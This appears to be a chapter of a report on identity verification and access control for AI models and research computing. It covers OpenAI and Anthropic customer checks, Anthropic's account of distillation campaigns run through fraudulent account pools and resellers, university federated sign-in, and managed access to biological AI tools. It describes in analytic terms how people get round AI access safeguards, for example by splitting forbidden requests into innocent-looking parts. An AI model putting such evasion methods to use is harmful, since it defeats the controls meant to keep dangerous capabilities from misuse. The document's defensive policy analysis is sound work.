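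OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a verification result, though some applicants may get a retry or an appeal. This rule makes sense for security, because if support agents could turn a failure into a pass, attackers would focus on deceiving or bribing them and might have less need for forged passports. The rule also prevents favours for customers who spend a lot.

The same rule makes an incorrect rejection very hard to correct. NIST's guidelines allow trusted referees for unusual cases, and the 2024 cloud proposal would have required some form of redress. OpenAI could do something similar without lowering the standard of proof or letting ordinary support agents approve people. A separate team could compare Persona's result with the one OpenAI stored and correct any copying error. It could also let a company start again if the wrong employee took the selfie.

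A refused applicant keeps ordinary access to OpenAI's products, which limits the harm of a refusal. But ordinary access may not be much use to a tester whose work depends on the restricted functions.

### Why let defenders in at all

OpenAI could avoid these disputes by keeping its most capable cybersecurity models to itself. But it argues that attackers will soon use AI at much greater speed and scale, and that defenders have a short time to find and repair flaws first. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that it does not expect the extra identity and use-case information to prevent all misuse.

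The broader policy idea, differential access, is to give defenders more capable tools than attackers can get. A developer would promote the least risky tools widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few users. It would choose those users by how securely they can handle a model and how much other people depend on them. Blue resembles managed access, while Red is closer to denial by default with exceptions.

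Advocates of differential access point out that refusing everyone also does harm. Attackers may steal a model, build their own or use a freely available one that is only slightly weaker. If attackers already have comparable tools, turning away an honest defender leaves systems less safe and hardly slows the attackers. If OpenAI's models are far ahead, one hijacked Red account could give an attacker capabilities unavailable elsewhere, and strict checks are easier to justify. The right level of strictness therefore depends on how far OpenAI's models are ahead of the tools attackers can otherwise get, which changes whenever a developer releases a stronger open model.

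Differential access also requires more than proof of identity. A hospital with an outdated network may badly need help but be unable to protect a powerful model. A skilled freelancer such as Vane may be able to protect one but have no company to vouch for him. After confirming who they are, OpenAI still has to decide whether either should have the model, based on what they say about their work, and much of that work has no official record.

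## Anthropic's ownership rule and networks of fraudulent accounts

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not sell access to them in China, Russia, Iran and some other places. For a long time, a Chinese company could get around this by applying through a subsidiary in another country. In September 2025, Anthropic added a condition about who owns the customer, which is much harder to check than where it is registered. Its later investigations of fake accounts relied on evidence of how people use and pay for accounts rather than on what they file.

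### The rule of September 2025

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations that are controlled, through their ownership, from places where Anthropic does not offer its products, regardless of where the organisations operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. The ban took effect immediately, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called it the first time a major US AI company had publicly and formally excluded customers because of foreign ownership, and reported that it could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions.

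Anthropic argues that the law in places like China can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also feared that subsidiaries would help their parents copy Claude's abilities. The rule is broad enough to exclude a Chinese-owned furniture maker in Germany that only wants help with its invoices. But if the concern is legal pressure on the parent company, it applies however well the subsidiary behaves.

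A valid registration in another country is no evidence of whether a customer complies with Anthropic's ownership rule. Harrow Lane could be a properly registered British company, with a registration number that matches Companies House records, whether its majority shareholder is in Leeds or Shanghai.

Anthropic's announcement does not explain how to count ownership through a chain of companies. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of Harrow Lane. Multiplying the shares gives the Shanghai company 36% of Harrow Lane, which is below the threshold. But the Shanghai company can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can outvote Harrow Lane's other shareholders, so the announcement's broader wording about control would probably cover this case.

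As with the chip rules, a cousin in Shanghai who secretly owned most of Harrow Lane would not trigger the 50% test, because the cousin is not a company. The wording about control might still apply, but only if Anthropic knew about the cousin.

Anthropic's *Commercial terms* require customers and their users to comply with its policy on supported regions. A customer that hides a disqualifying owner therefore risks breaking its contract as well as losing its account. But accepting the terms is just another statement by the customer, and a company willing to lie about its owner will presumably accept them.

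### What Anthropic asks customers to prove

Anthropic does not verify every user's identity. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it may ask for verification when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country can also prompt a check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

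An individual must photograph an original government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, which OpenAI also uses, runs the check. Someone verifying an organisation must do the same and also supply the organisation's legal name, address and registration number.

That list contains no share register, group accounts or names of owners. It also omits proof that the person with the passport may act for the organisation, although OpenAI sometimes requests such proof. Anthropic may ask large customers for more during contract negotiations, but it has no known published method for checking ownership. Under the published requirements, a Singapore subsidiary that the rule bars could answer every question truthfully and still pass business verification.

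Anthropic may still ban a verified account for repeated violations, creation from an unsupported location, or use by someone underage, according to Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. A user who thinks a ban was a mistake can appeal, and Anthropic can consult the ID records Persona holds when reviewing the case. This gives an honest user a better chance of correcting an error than OpenAI's rule against manual overrides does, but it also lets an attacker try to deceive the reviewer.

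### Three campaigns to copy Claude

Developers often make cheaper versions of their own AI models through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. A competitor can also distill somebody else's model, which Anthropic forbids.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. The accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

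| Company | Exchanges | Grounds Anthropic gave for naming the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing linked the accounts; request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata and technical infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

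The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each (16 million ÷ 24,000). Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but a busy programmer could send that many requests in a few weeks. A per-account limit low enough to stop the campaigns would have stopped many honest customers first.

The three companies reached Claude through resellers that run large pools of accounts and sell access to people who cannot or will not buy it directly. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, though it did not say how many of these were among the 24,000. The network spread its traffic across Anthropic's own API and outside cloud platforms, and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

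Control of an account is divided in such a network. The named account holder is either fictitious or a victim of theft. The reseller chooses which account to send a request through, and the reseller's customer decides what the request contains.

### How Anthropic linked the accounts

The filings for these accounts might have looked ordinary individually. Anthropic connected the accounts by comparing records that the applicants had not written for the company.

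Payment records are a familiar source of evidence about who controls an account. If 50 supposed strangers pay with the same card, one person or organisation is probably paying for all of them, and the card company has a record that the applicants cannot edit. The explanation may be innocent, such as an employer paying for its staff. A stolen card is also misleading, because the name on it belongs to the victim.

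Timing can link accounts that pay separately. Anthropic thought DeepSeek's accounts were splitting up work so that the group could handle more requests without any account attracting attention. Suppose four unrelated accounts each have a 1 in 20 chance of starting a burst of work in any ten-minute period. The chance that the other three start in the same period as the first is then 1 in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20), and this would be very unlikely to happen every day by coincidence. But real accounts are not fully independent, because programmers schedule jobs on the hour and a class of students may all start their homework on the same evening.

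The requests help to separate these cases. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which would not look suspicious on its own. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A class of students might send similar questions on the same evening, but would be unlikely to send that many.

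Payment, timing and content can show that accounts act together. Anthropic relied more on request metadata to name the company behind them. This is the technical information that accompanies a request, such as its time and internet address. Anthropic reports that metadata led to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior people at Moonshot. This is potentially much stronger evidence because it connects the accounts to people outside the reseller's network. But Anthropic did not publish which details matched, so outsiders cannot judge how unusual the match was.

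Some metadata comes from the user's own software, so the user could alter it, and it isn't always strictly independent. Someone could plant a rival's details to embarrass them, but doing so across millions of requests would be expensive. When the metadata doesn't match the name on the account, a more likely explanation is that the user invented the name at sign-up and forgot that their software would later send identifying details.

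For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. The switch by itself is weak evidence of who controlled the accounts, since honest customers also try new models quickly. The match with the product plans is stronger evidence because the reseller did not write them.

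In some cases other companies had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. The value of this as corroboration depends on what led them to look. If another company had traced the same accounts to Moonshot before speaking to Anthropic, the two findings would support each other. If the company instead searched its records for suspicious IP addresses that Anthropic had sent, a match would confirm that the addresses were active on both platforms but would add no evidence of who was behind them.

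### Accounts that act together may serve different companies

Anthropic's investigation of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, shows that linked accounts do not necessarily serve a single user. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, over nine times the February total. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who attributed every request to Alibaba would have been wrong about part of the traffic.

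Even one account can have many users. Anthropic investigated an account that someone had used to draft a grant application for research on poxviruses, and traced its sign-ins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had drafted the grant application in about an hour. The question of who controlled the account has no single answer, because different customers directed it from one hour to the next.

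Stolen access creates the opposite problem, because the account holder is real and may be entirely honest. In another case, criminals took an AI key from a company's software supplier and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Better identity proofing would only have confirmed that the account holder was real.

None of this evidence proves who legally owns a company. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious or disclosed links to MiniMax. The shell company sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax wanted to collect customers' conversations for training. That is plausible, but an unrelated reseller might offer the same selection, because customers in China can already buy Chinese models directly. Share records, loans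 or messages between the two companies would be better evidence of ownership, but Anthropic has published none.

This gap matters less for stopping abuse than for applying the ownership rule. Anthropic can ban accounts that extract training data without knowing who owns the company behind them, and it tries to trace activity to an organisation so it can act against the whole group at once. But an honest-looking new applicant has no history of use to examine, so Anthropic has to rely on ownership documents or accept the applicant's word.

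### Support for the accusations

Anthropic made the February attribution itself and expressed high confidence in it, but did not publish the account records, so nobody outside the company could repeat the analysis. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and supports stricter export controls on China, and it presented the campaigns as a further argument for those controls. These are reasons to look for independent confirmation, though they do not make the findings false.

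DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are not known to have publicly addressed the evidence in detail. The lack of a detailed reply is not an admission, especially since Anthropic has not released records that the companies could rebut. However, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* observed that Anthropic gave a detailed explanation, which OpenAI had not done when it accused DeepSeek of similar conduct.

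Other AI companies reported similar attacks. Lawfare lists OpenAI and Google alongside Anthropic, and mentions a campaign of 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed firms based in China. These reports make it more believable that such campaigns happen, but they do not confirm who used Anthropic's 24,000 accounts.

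The US government has since endorsed the main accusation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused China-based entities of large-scale distillation, though he argued that the copied models' abilities might not hold up as detection improved. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, including all three from February. The NSA and the FBI can draw on intelligence that no AI company has, so their agreement gives the accusation some support.

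It is uncertain how much weight the advisory should carry as corroboration. The agencies list the models that each company copied and the approximate dates, but these are conclusions rather than evidence that a reader could check. If the agencies relied on data from Anthropic and other AI companies, the advisory would partly repeat the original accusation. The agencies also include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3. They date R1 to early 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

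The agencies go further than Anthropic's February account by calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's wider AI sector. Qian, a commentator quoted by ASIS International, is even more cautious, saying that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Based on the public evidence, Chinese developers likely used networks of false accounts to collect outputs from Claude. Exactly how the traffic was divided among them, and how much their models benefited, is much less certain.

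### Who else buys from unofficial resellers

These networks also have ordinary customers, though most discussion of them concerns AI developers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial resellers, which it calls shadow APIs, and traces demand for them to regional restrictions and high prices. Large AI conferences accept many papers from places such as China, where researchers cannot buy the leading models directly. Students and individual researchers may also be unable to afford prices meant for businesses.

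Buying from a reseller is therefore poor evidence that somebody plans to copy a model. If three of a reseller's 1,000 customers were AI developers, closing its accounts would stop those three but also cut off the other 997. Anthropic may still be right to close the accounts, because the reseller has no permission to operate.

Those customers may not receive the model they pay for. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) reports an audit by Zhang and colleagues in which 45.83% of identity checks on shadow APIs failed. The auditors sent the services chosen questions and compared their answers with those of known models. The percentage equals 11 in 24, so the number of checks may have been small. Even so, a receipt for access to Claude does not prove that the buyer's requests reached Anthropic.

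Anthropic alleges that the reverse happened at Moonshot, which over ten days passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. One customer was an engineer at a large Chinese state company, whose requests contained the company's internal code. Anyone judging by the contents would have concluded that the state company was evading Anthropic's restrictions, but the engineer had no way of knowing that Claude was involved.

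Some developers can distill Claude without having accounts. According to Anthropic, resellers save conversations with Claude and sell them, and the Chinese AI company SenseTime used purchased conversations for distillation. Checking SenseTime's own accounts would not have revealed this, because the conversations came from other people's accounts.

### Comparing records across providers

A network that spreads its requests over several companies can look small to each one, much as a company can rent chips from several operators and stay below the licence threshold at each. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud platform, one company may hold the billing records and another the contents of the requests.

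The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests between models. They also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use and for subscriptions with unusually heavy traffic. A start-up might show both signs on the day it launches a product, so they are better reasons to question the account holder than to close the account.

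Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The White House plans to give AI companies information about distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International. Competition law may limit what rival AI companies can exchange, as it may for cloud providers.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly marks a university's internet address as part of a reseller network and four others block it on that basis, a sixth might mistake the five decisions for separate findings. Providers could reduce this risk by recording who first made a finding and on what evidence.

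Cooperation has not kept determined operators away for long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that supplied Claude to researchers in unsupported regions and worked with partners to take down the relays it used. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

### Stronger checks for students, researchers and start-ups

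After the February investigation, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. It said it did so because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these three routes most often. It did not describe the new checks or publish figures for each route.

Fraudsters probably imitate applicants such as start-ups and independent security researchers because providers have to expect thin records from them. A start-up founded last month has no trading history or published accounts, and an independent researcher may have no employer to confirm the work. A provider that demanded the same documents from them as from an established company would turn most of them away, but accepting less evidence also makes it easier for a convincing imitator to gain access. Special programmes for these applicants may also offer cheaper or wider access,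 which would make imitating them more profitable.

More documents written by the applicant would not help much. A student's university email address is somewhat better evidence, because the university issued it, but the student may have graduated or sold it. The university could confirm who is enrolled now and who supervises them, if it were willing.

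## Research institutions that vouch for their users

Universities already confirm who their members are to many outside services. When a student signs in with a university password to read a journal article, the university checks the password and sends the publisher a signed statement about the student, without sharing the password. This arrangement, called federated sign-in, could also give a compute provider or an AI company a second record about an applicant that the applicant did not write.

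Suppose Lena Orrin, an invented virologist at the equally invented Fenmoor University, signs in to a supercomputing centre.

1. She chooses Fenmoor from a list on the centre's website, which sends her browser to Fenmoor's own sign-in page.
2. She enters her password there, and perhaps uses a security key.
3. Fenmoor sends the centre a statement that contains an identifier for her and may add other facts, for example that she belongs to the faculty.
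4. The centre checks the signature on the statement against a certificate it already trusts, then decides what she may do.

The signature shows that Fenmoor sent the statement and that nobody altered it on the way. The statement is independent of Orrin as long as she cannot edit Fenmoor's staff records. Harrow Lane could install the same software, but Petrie could then write her own staff record and have the company sign it. That signature would be just as valid, so a service also needs to know whether the applicant controls the records.

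### What a university's statement can say

REFEDS is a group that writes common rules for research and education sign-ins. Its Assurance Framework (2023) gives institutions a standard way to describe the checks behind their statements about users. The framework covers whether an identifier belongs to only one person, how carefully the institution checked that person's identity, and how up to date the record of their affiliation is.

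| Identity claim | What the institution has done |
|---|---|
| Low | Accepted the person's own account of who they are, and confirmed that they control an email address or other contact |
| Medium | Seen identity evidence that appears genuine and appears to belong to the person |
| High | Also checked any security features in the evidence, and confirmed with a trusted source that the identity exists |
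| Local enterprise | Applied whatever checks it considers good enough for its own critical systems, such as those holding staff or student data |

The local-enterprise claim describes how much risk the institution accepts, so it may not suit another service. Fenmoor has good reason to protect its payroll because it would bear the loss, but it might lose very little if someone misused its members' access to a virus-design model.

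The meaning of "high" depends on the framework's version. In the first version, an institution could base a claim of "high" on either of two outside standards, and the service could not tell which. Version 2.0 sets its own criteria and requires a separate marker to show that they apply. Without the marker, the service has to assume the older, less certain meaning.

Some institutions reuse login names. If Orrin leaves, Fenmoor could give her login name to a new L. Orrin after a year, and that person might then be able to open her old supercomputer account without stealing anything. REFEDS defines a claim that institutions can use to warn services about this practice, and suggests closing an account if nobody has signed in for a year.

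REFEDS bundles the claims into two profiles so that services don't have to read each one. Cappuccino is for low-risk research, and Espresso is for uses that need a verified identity. Espresso requires the high identity claim. Any affiliation the institution sends must also be no more than 31 days out of date, but the institution doesn't have to send one. An Espresso statement can therefore show that Fenmoor checked Orrin's identity well without showing that she still works there.

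Neither profile covers how she signed in. REFEDS has separate rules for that and advises services that need high assurance to require a second factor as well as a password.

### Who made the claim

A university's statement may come from a database, a professor or an official who can sign for the whole institution. GA4GH, an international alliance that sets standards for sharing genetic data, distinguishes these sources in its Passport specification. A Passport is a collection of signed claims called visas. Each visa records the organisation behind the claim, the date of the claim and an expiry time, and most can also record the kind of authority behind it.

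| Mark | Origin of the claim | A possible claim about Orrin |
|---|---|---|
| *self* | Orrin | She accepts the rules for using the data |
| *peer* | Someone at the named organisation who has the same status | Another recognised researcher confirms that she is one |
| *system* | The organisation's stored records | The staff database lists her as faculty |
| *so* | A signing official, whose duties include binding the organisation | Fenmoor confirms that she is faculty |
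| *dac* | A data access committee or similar authority | She may use a particular dataset |

If a visa has no mark, the service must treat the authority behind it as unknown. A *self* mark is suitable for Orrin's statement that she accepts the rules, since she is the right person to make it, but it does not corroborate her claim about her job.

The signing official has more authority than the staff database but may be less accurate. An official could sign a list of faculty once a year, while the payroll system removes people when they leave. One of the specification's examples accepts either source as evidence of a faculty post. A careful service might want the official to vouch that Orrin is a genuine researcher and a database record showing that she is still employed.

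The age of a claim is easy to miss. In another GA4GH example, a faculty visa looks recent because it expires two weeks after its issue, but the signing official made the underlying statement about 351 days before the issue date. A service may set its own limit on the age of statements. It would reject this visa under a 180-day limit, but under a 365-day limit it could still grant access for about two weeks.

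Passports exist partly because committees that control genetic data find it hard to verify applicants. GA4GH reports that a single access request can take months. A visa lets a committee reuse a check that a university has made, but it doesn't make the check more reliable. Universities can also use the same term differently, so "faculty" can mean a researcher at one and a teacher at another.

### A supercomputer account from application to closure

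ACCESS, which the US National Science Foundation launched in 2022, allocates time on publicly funded supercomputers. A project leader applies for time and can then add colleagues and students. The evidence of who controls an account changes as the project goes on.

1. **Application.** Orrin describes her research and gives her post. Fenmoor's statement can corroborate the post, and a funder's record can corroborate that the project has a grant. Neither shows that she will use the machine for that project.
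2. **Adding users.** Orrin adds a student, Jonas Pell. Fenmoor can confirm that he is a student, but only Orrin says that he works on the project. She wants his help, so she is not a disinterested witness.
3. **Use.** The centre's own software records which account ran each job, when, and on how many processors. Users cannot normally edit these records. They identify the account, though, so if three students share Pell's login they cannot show which of them submitted a job.
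4. **Expiry.** If the project has an end date, the centre can close every account then without waiting for anyone to report a change.
5. **Early departure.** If Pell leaves Fenmoor halfway through, somebody has to notice.

A fixed end date limits how long a forgotten account stays open. Ordinary commercial accounts lack this safeguard because customers can keep paying indefinitely. However, an end date does not prevent someone else from taking over an account soon after approval, or help detect it.

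Sign-in can also pass through a proxy, a service that connects many universities to many computing centres. A proposed text in the *Guideline on the exchange of specific assurance information between Infrastructures*, from GÉANT, Europe's research network organisation, says that a proxy's claim about a person's current affiliation should describe their affiliation with the proxy. Under this wording, a centre would be wrong to read the claim as evidence of Pell's place at Fenmoor, because it shows only that the proxy still lists him.

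### A researcher who leaves but can still sign in

Under the REFEDS framework, an institution can make a freshness claim that a person's affiliation reflects its official records to within 31 days, or to within one working day. That period starts when somebody changes the official record, which may be well after the person leaves.

Suppose Pell withdraws from his degree on 1 June. The student office is busy and doesn't record the change until 20 June, when it backdates it to 1 June. Under the 31-day claim, Fenmoor's sign-in system has until 21 July to reflect the change. For 50 days, Fenmoor could tell the supercomputing centre that Pell is a current student without violating the framework. If Fenmoor's policy lets students keep their status until the end of the next semester, the delay could be much longer.

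Even then, REFEDS requires Fenmoor only to change the affiliation it sends to outside services, not to close Pell's login. The centre would receive the new affiliation when Pell next signed in through Fenmoor, but supercomputer users often skip the university's login page and connect with a cryptographic key stored on their own computer. If the centre accepts keys that never expire, Pell may keep access until the project ends.

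The GA4GH specification offers a partial remedy. A committee can make its approval conditional on another visa, such as one showing that Orrin is still faculty at Fenmoor, so that the approval no longer counts once that visa expires. But GA4GH treats the expiry time as a cut-off for new access, after which a service should begin to remove existing access, so a session or a downloaded file may outlast the visa.

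Some services make users prove their affiliation again. UW-Madison Libraries tell users of ICPSR, an archive of social science data, to sign in from campus every six months. Someone who has left the university would have to return to campus to keep access, which is a simple and quite effective obstacle. The rule also inconveniences honest members who work elsewhere, and it allows people who leave up to six months of continued access.

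OpenAI gives some researchers credits for using its models. Its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* ties the credits to the account and institution in the approved application, and a researcher who changes institutions must apply again. If a researcher doesn't report a move, OpenAI would need to hear about it from the old university or check the researcher's affiliation again itself.

However, leaving a university does not always end a person's right to use the computer. Pell might transfer to another university and finish a joint paper with Orrin. Closing his account automatically would stop legitimate work. The centre could instead suspend the account when his affiliation changes and ask Orrin whether he is still on the project. Her answer is not fully independent, but she is the person most likely to know.

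### Managed access to biological AI models

Biology gives AI companies a strong reason to ask institutions about their users. Someone who asks which parts of a virus are recognised by human antibodies could be developing a vaccine or trying to make the virus harder to stop. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that filters on a model's output are badly suited to biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new design will do, and they propose know-your-customer (KYC) checks modelled on those of banks.

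*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sets out a more detailed scheme. The evidence required depends on how dangerous the tool is and whether the user can download it.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
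| 2 | A general model of proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 | Redesigns a gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

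The checks are lighter for API users because the host can watch what they do and revoke their access. Someone who downloads the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on.

A user might need only an institutional email address and a plausible affiliation to count as identifiable and legitimate. Carter and Butchello suggest that a provider look at the website of any institution it has never heard of, but the website is weak evidence if the applicant wrote it. To establish a reason for access, the provider could hold a video call or check a government ID, then look for publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission.

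For a specific project, the provider could look at grant documents and talk to someone else at the institution who knows the plans. That conversation could be the best evidence in the scheme, because it is about the work itself and comes from another person. The provider should find the colleague's telephone number through the university, because a number supplied by Orrin could belong to someone posing as a colleague.

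The framework is a proposal based on interviews, case studies and a workshop, and NTI has not tested how many dishonest applicants it would stop. Jaime Yassif of NTI said in 2026 that the next steps were to define the risk levels clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate the approach. Carter and Butchello expect the higher levels to need extra money and staff, which many academic developers don't have.

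OpenAI runs an access scheme for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life sciences research. The scheme began in April 2026 with selected organisations, and Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen and Moderna among the first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a verified member with authority to represent the organisation applies and describes the intended research. After OpenAI's reviews, a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms and authorise activation. The published steps do not require two different people, so one person in a small company might do both.

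Fenmoor's researchers could not all use the model just because one laboratory had approval. OpenAI states that a university email address does not extend approval to every department or lab. A US university laboratory without an enterprise agreement applies through its head or a designated lead. Approving laboratories separately is sensible because confirmation that someone is faculty does not distinguish a virologist from a music teacher. But OpenAI then relies on the head of the laboratory for much of what it knows about its members.

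### Verification for particular topics

A general AI model answers questions on many topics, so a provider could ask for evidence only when a user reaches a sensitive one, as Wybitul (2025) proposes in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. A classifier would sort the model's answers into categories, and the system would check whether the user had the right credential for each category. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge needs no verification, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.

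The advantage is clearest for requests that models now refuse. An honest virologist who gets a refusal today could get verified and receive an answer, while everyone else would be no worse off. Wybitul also wants to restrict some questions that models now answer, because an attacker can split a forbidden request into several innocent-looking ones. Those restrictions would impose a new burden on honest users.

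He puts the cost of an ID check at under $2 per user, paid once. His own source for one of the services, Stripe Identity, lists prices starting at $2, so his figure is closer to a minimum. It also leaves out staff time, which would add $20 if a reviewer earning $40 an hour spent 30 minutes confirming a foreign biosafety certificate. His other example of a cheap system is ORCID, which gives researchers a permanent identifier. Anyone can register for one, so an ORCID number alone does not corroborate an identity.

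To estimate the burden, Wybitul searched the topic labels of a million conversations with Claude for terms such as "virus" and "genom". Matching topics made up 0.85% of the total. He considers this an upper limit, since a real system would restrict only some of these topics. But the burden could fall on a small group of users. If one user in 100 is a biologist who asks about these subjects 85% of the time, and nobody else asks about them, the average is also 0.85%. The biologists would then have to verify, and any who could not would lose most of what they use the model for.

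Wybitul also acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of facts that honest researchers need, and that the classifier will sometimes misjudge an answer. He notes that linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Certificates may be hard to get or unavailable in some countries, so he suggests working with regional authorities and offering manual approval in the meantime.

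Under his system, attackers would need real credentials instead of clever wording. Credentials are probably harder for most of them to get, but a stolen account with a biosafety certificate attached would become more valuable.

### A researcher with no institution

Suppose a protein chemist left a vaccine company after 20 years and now writes free software for antibody design at home. He has a passport, a good publication record and no employer. He would pass identity proofing easily, but most of the systems above would still have trouble assessing him, because they rely on an institution to judge whether his work is legitimate.

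Some access programmes exclude researchers who have no institution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* requires a faculty or postdoctoral post at an eligible institution and a publication in the past three years. These requirements may be a reasonable way to limit a special offer to academics, but they would be a poor test of whether someone can handle a sensitive biological model. GPT-Rosalind is open only to approved organisations and laboratories.

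The GA4GH specification at least allows an entry for Reke as a citizen scientist at "no.organization". A recognised researcher at Fenmoor could also act as a *peer* and confirm Reke's status, since the person vouching does not have to belong to the same organisation. However, a service may reject the peer's claim and require one from a signing official or a staff database.

Carter and Butchello's scheme is more flexible. Reke could show that he belongs to a relevant group and point to his publications, and they allow a "reasonable explanation" where other evidence is lacking. One of their interviewees thought it important to involve a person in these decisions rather than rely on automated checks. Reke would have more difficulty at the highest level, since he has no colleague for the provider to call and perhaps no grant. API access would be a fair compromise for many tools, because the host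 could monitor his requests without needing an employer to supervise him.

A university could also make Reke a visiting member and give him a login. He would then pass the same checks as Orrin, although Fenmoor might know little about what he does at home. If enough services demand an affiliation, some institutions may start granting them too freely, which would make affiliation weaker evidence for everyone.

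Lesser-known institutions face a milder version of the same problem. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A provider that recognises Fenmoor's name may accept its word in seconds but ask a good laboratory in a smaller country for several more documents.

### Who answers for a false statement

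Suppose Fenmoor wrongly tells a supercomputing centre that Pell passed a high-level identity check. REFEDS requires Fenmoor to run its sign-in system with organisational authority, publish a contact and respond to security incidents. Fenmoor must also document its procedures and record when and to what level it checked each person. These records could show whether a clerk made a mistake or Fenmoor never performed the checks it claimed.

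Each institution declares for itself that it meets the framework's criteria, which don't set a penalty or provide for compensation. The centre would have to rely on a contract, the rules of the national sign-in federation or the general law. It could also stop accepting Fenmoor's statements, but this would lock out every honest researcher there. Fenmoor may reasonably guess that the centre won't do that over one bad account.

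Under the GA4GH specification, a signing official has "direct authority (as part of their formal duties) to bind the organization" to the claim. If Fenmoor's official falsely calls Pell a researcher, Fenmoor cannot easily dismiss the claim as one professor's opinion. A *peer* or *system* mark does not carry this authority. However, visas do not generally name the person who made the claim, and GA4GH leaves detailed audit records to other systems. The service would know that Fenmoor vouched for the claim but would need Fenmoor's help to find out who made it.

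When an owner or administrator accepts OpenAI's terms for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI has a party it can hold to them. This is less clear for a university laboratory, because its head can say who works there but may have no authority to sign contracts for the university. If one of the students misuses the model, Fenmoor could say that it never vouched for that student.

Companies that make DNA to order often ask for more documentation when a customer wants a sequence resembling a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Carter and Butchello report that these companies may require proof that the institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. An AI company could ask for the same approval before giving Orrin a high-risk model. The company could then call a named official who knows what the laboratory is allowed to do and who would have to explain the signature if something went wrong.

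## Google's verification of Android developers

A programmer who writes phone apps alone has no biosafety officer or laboratory head to vouch for them. Google now asks such developers to prove who they are and, separately, that they control the apps they publish. The scheme governs app distribution, not access to AI models, but it shows how the two proofs differ, because a developer can pass one and fail the other.

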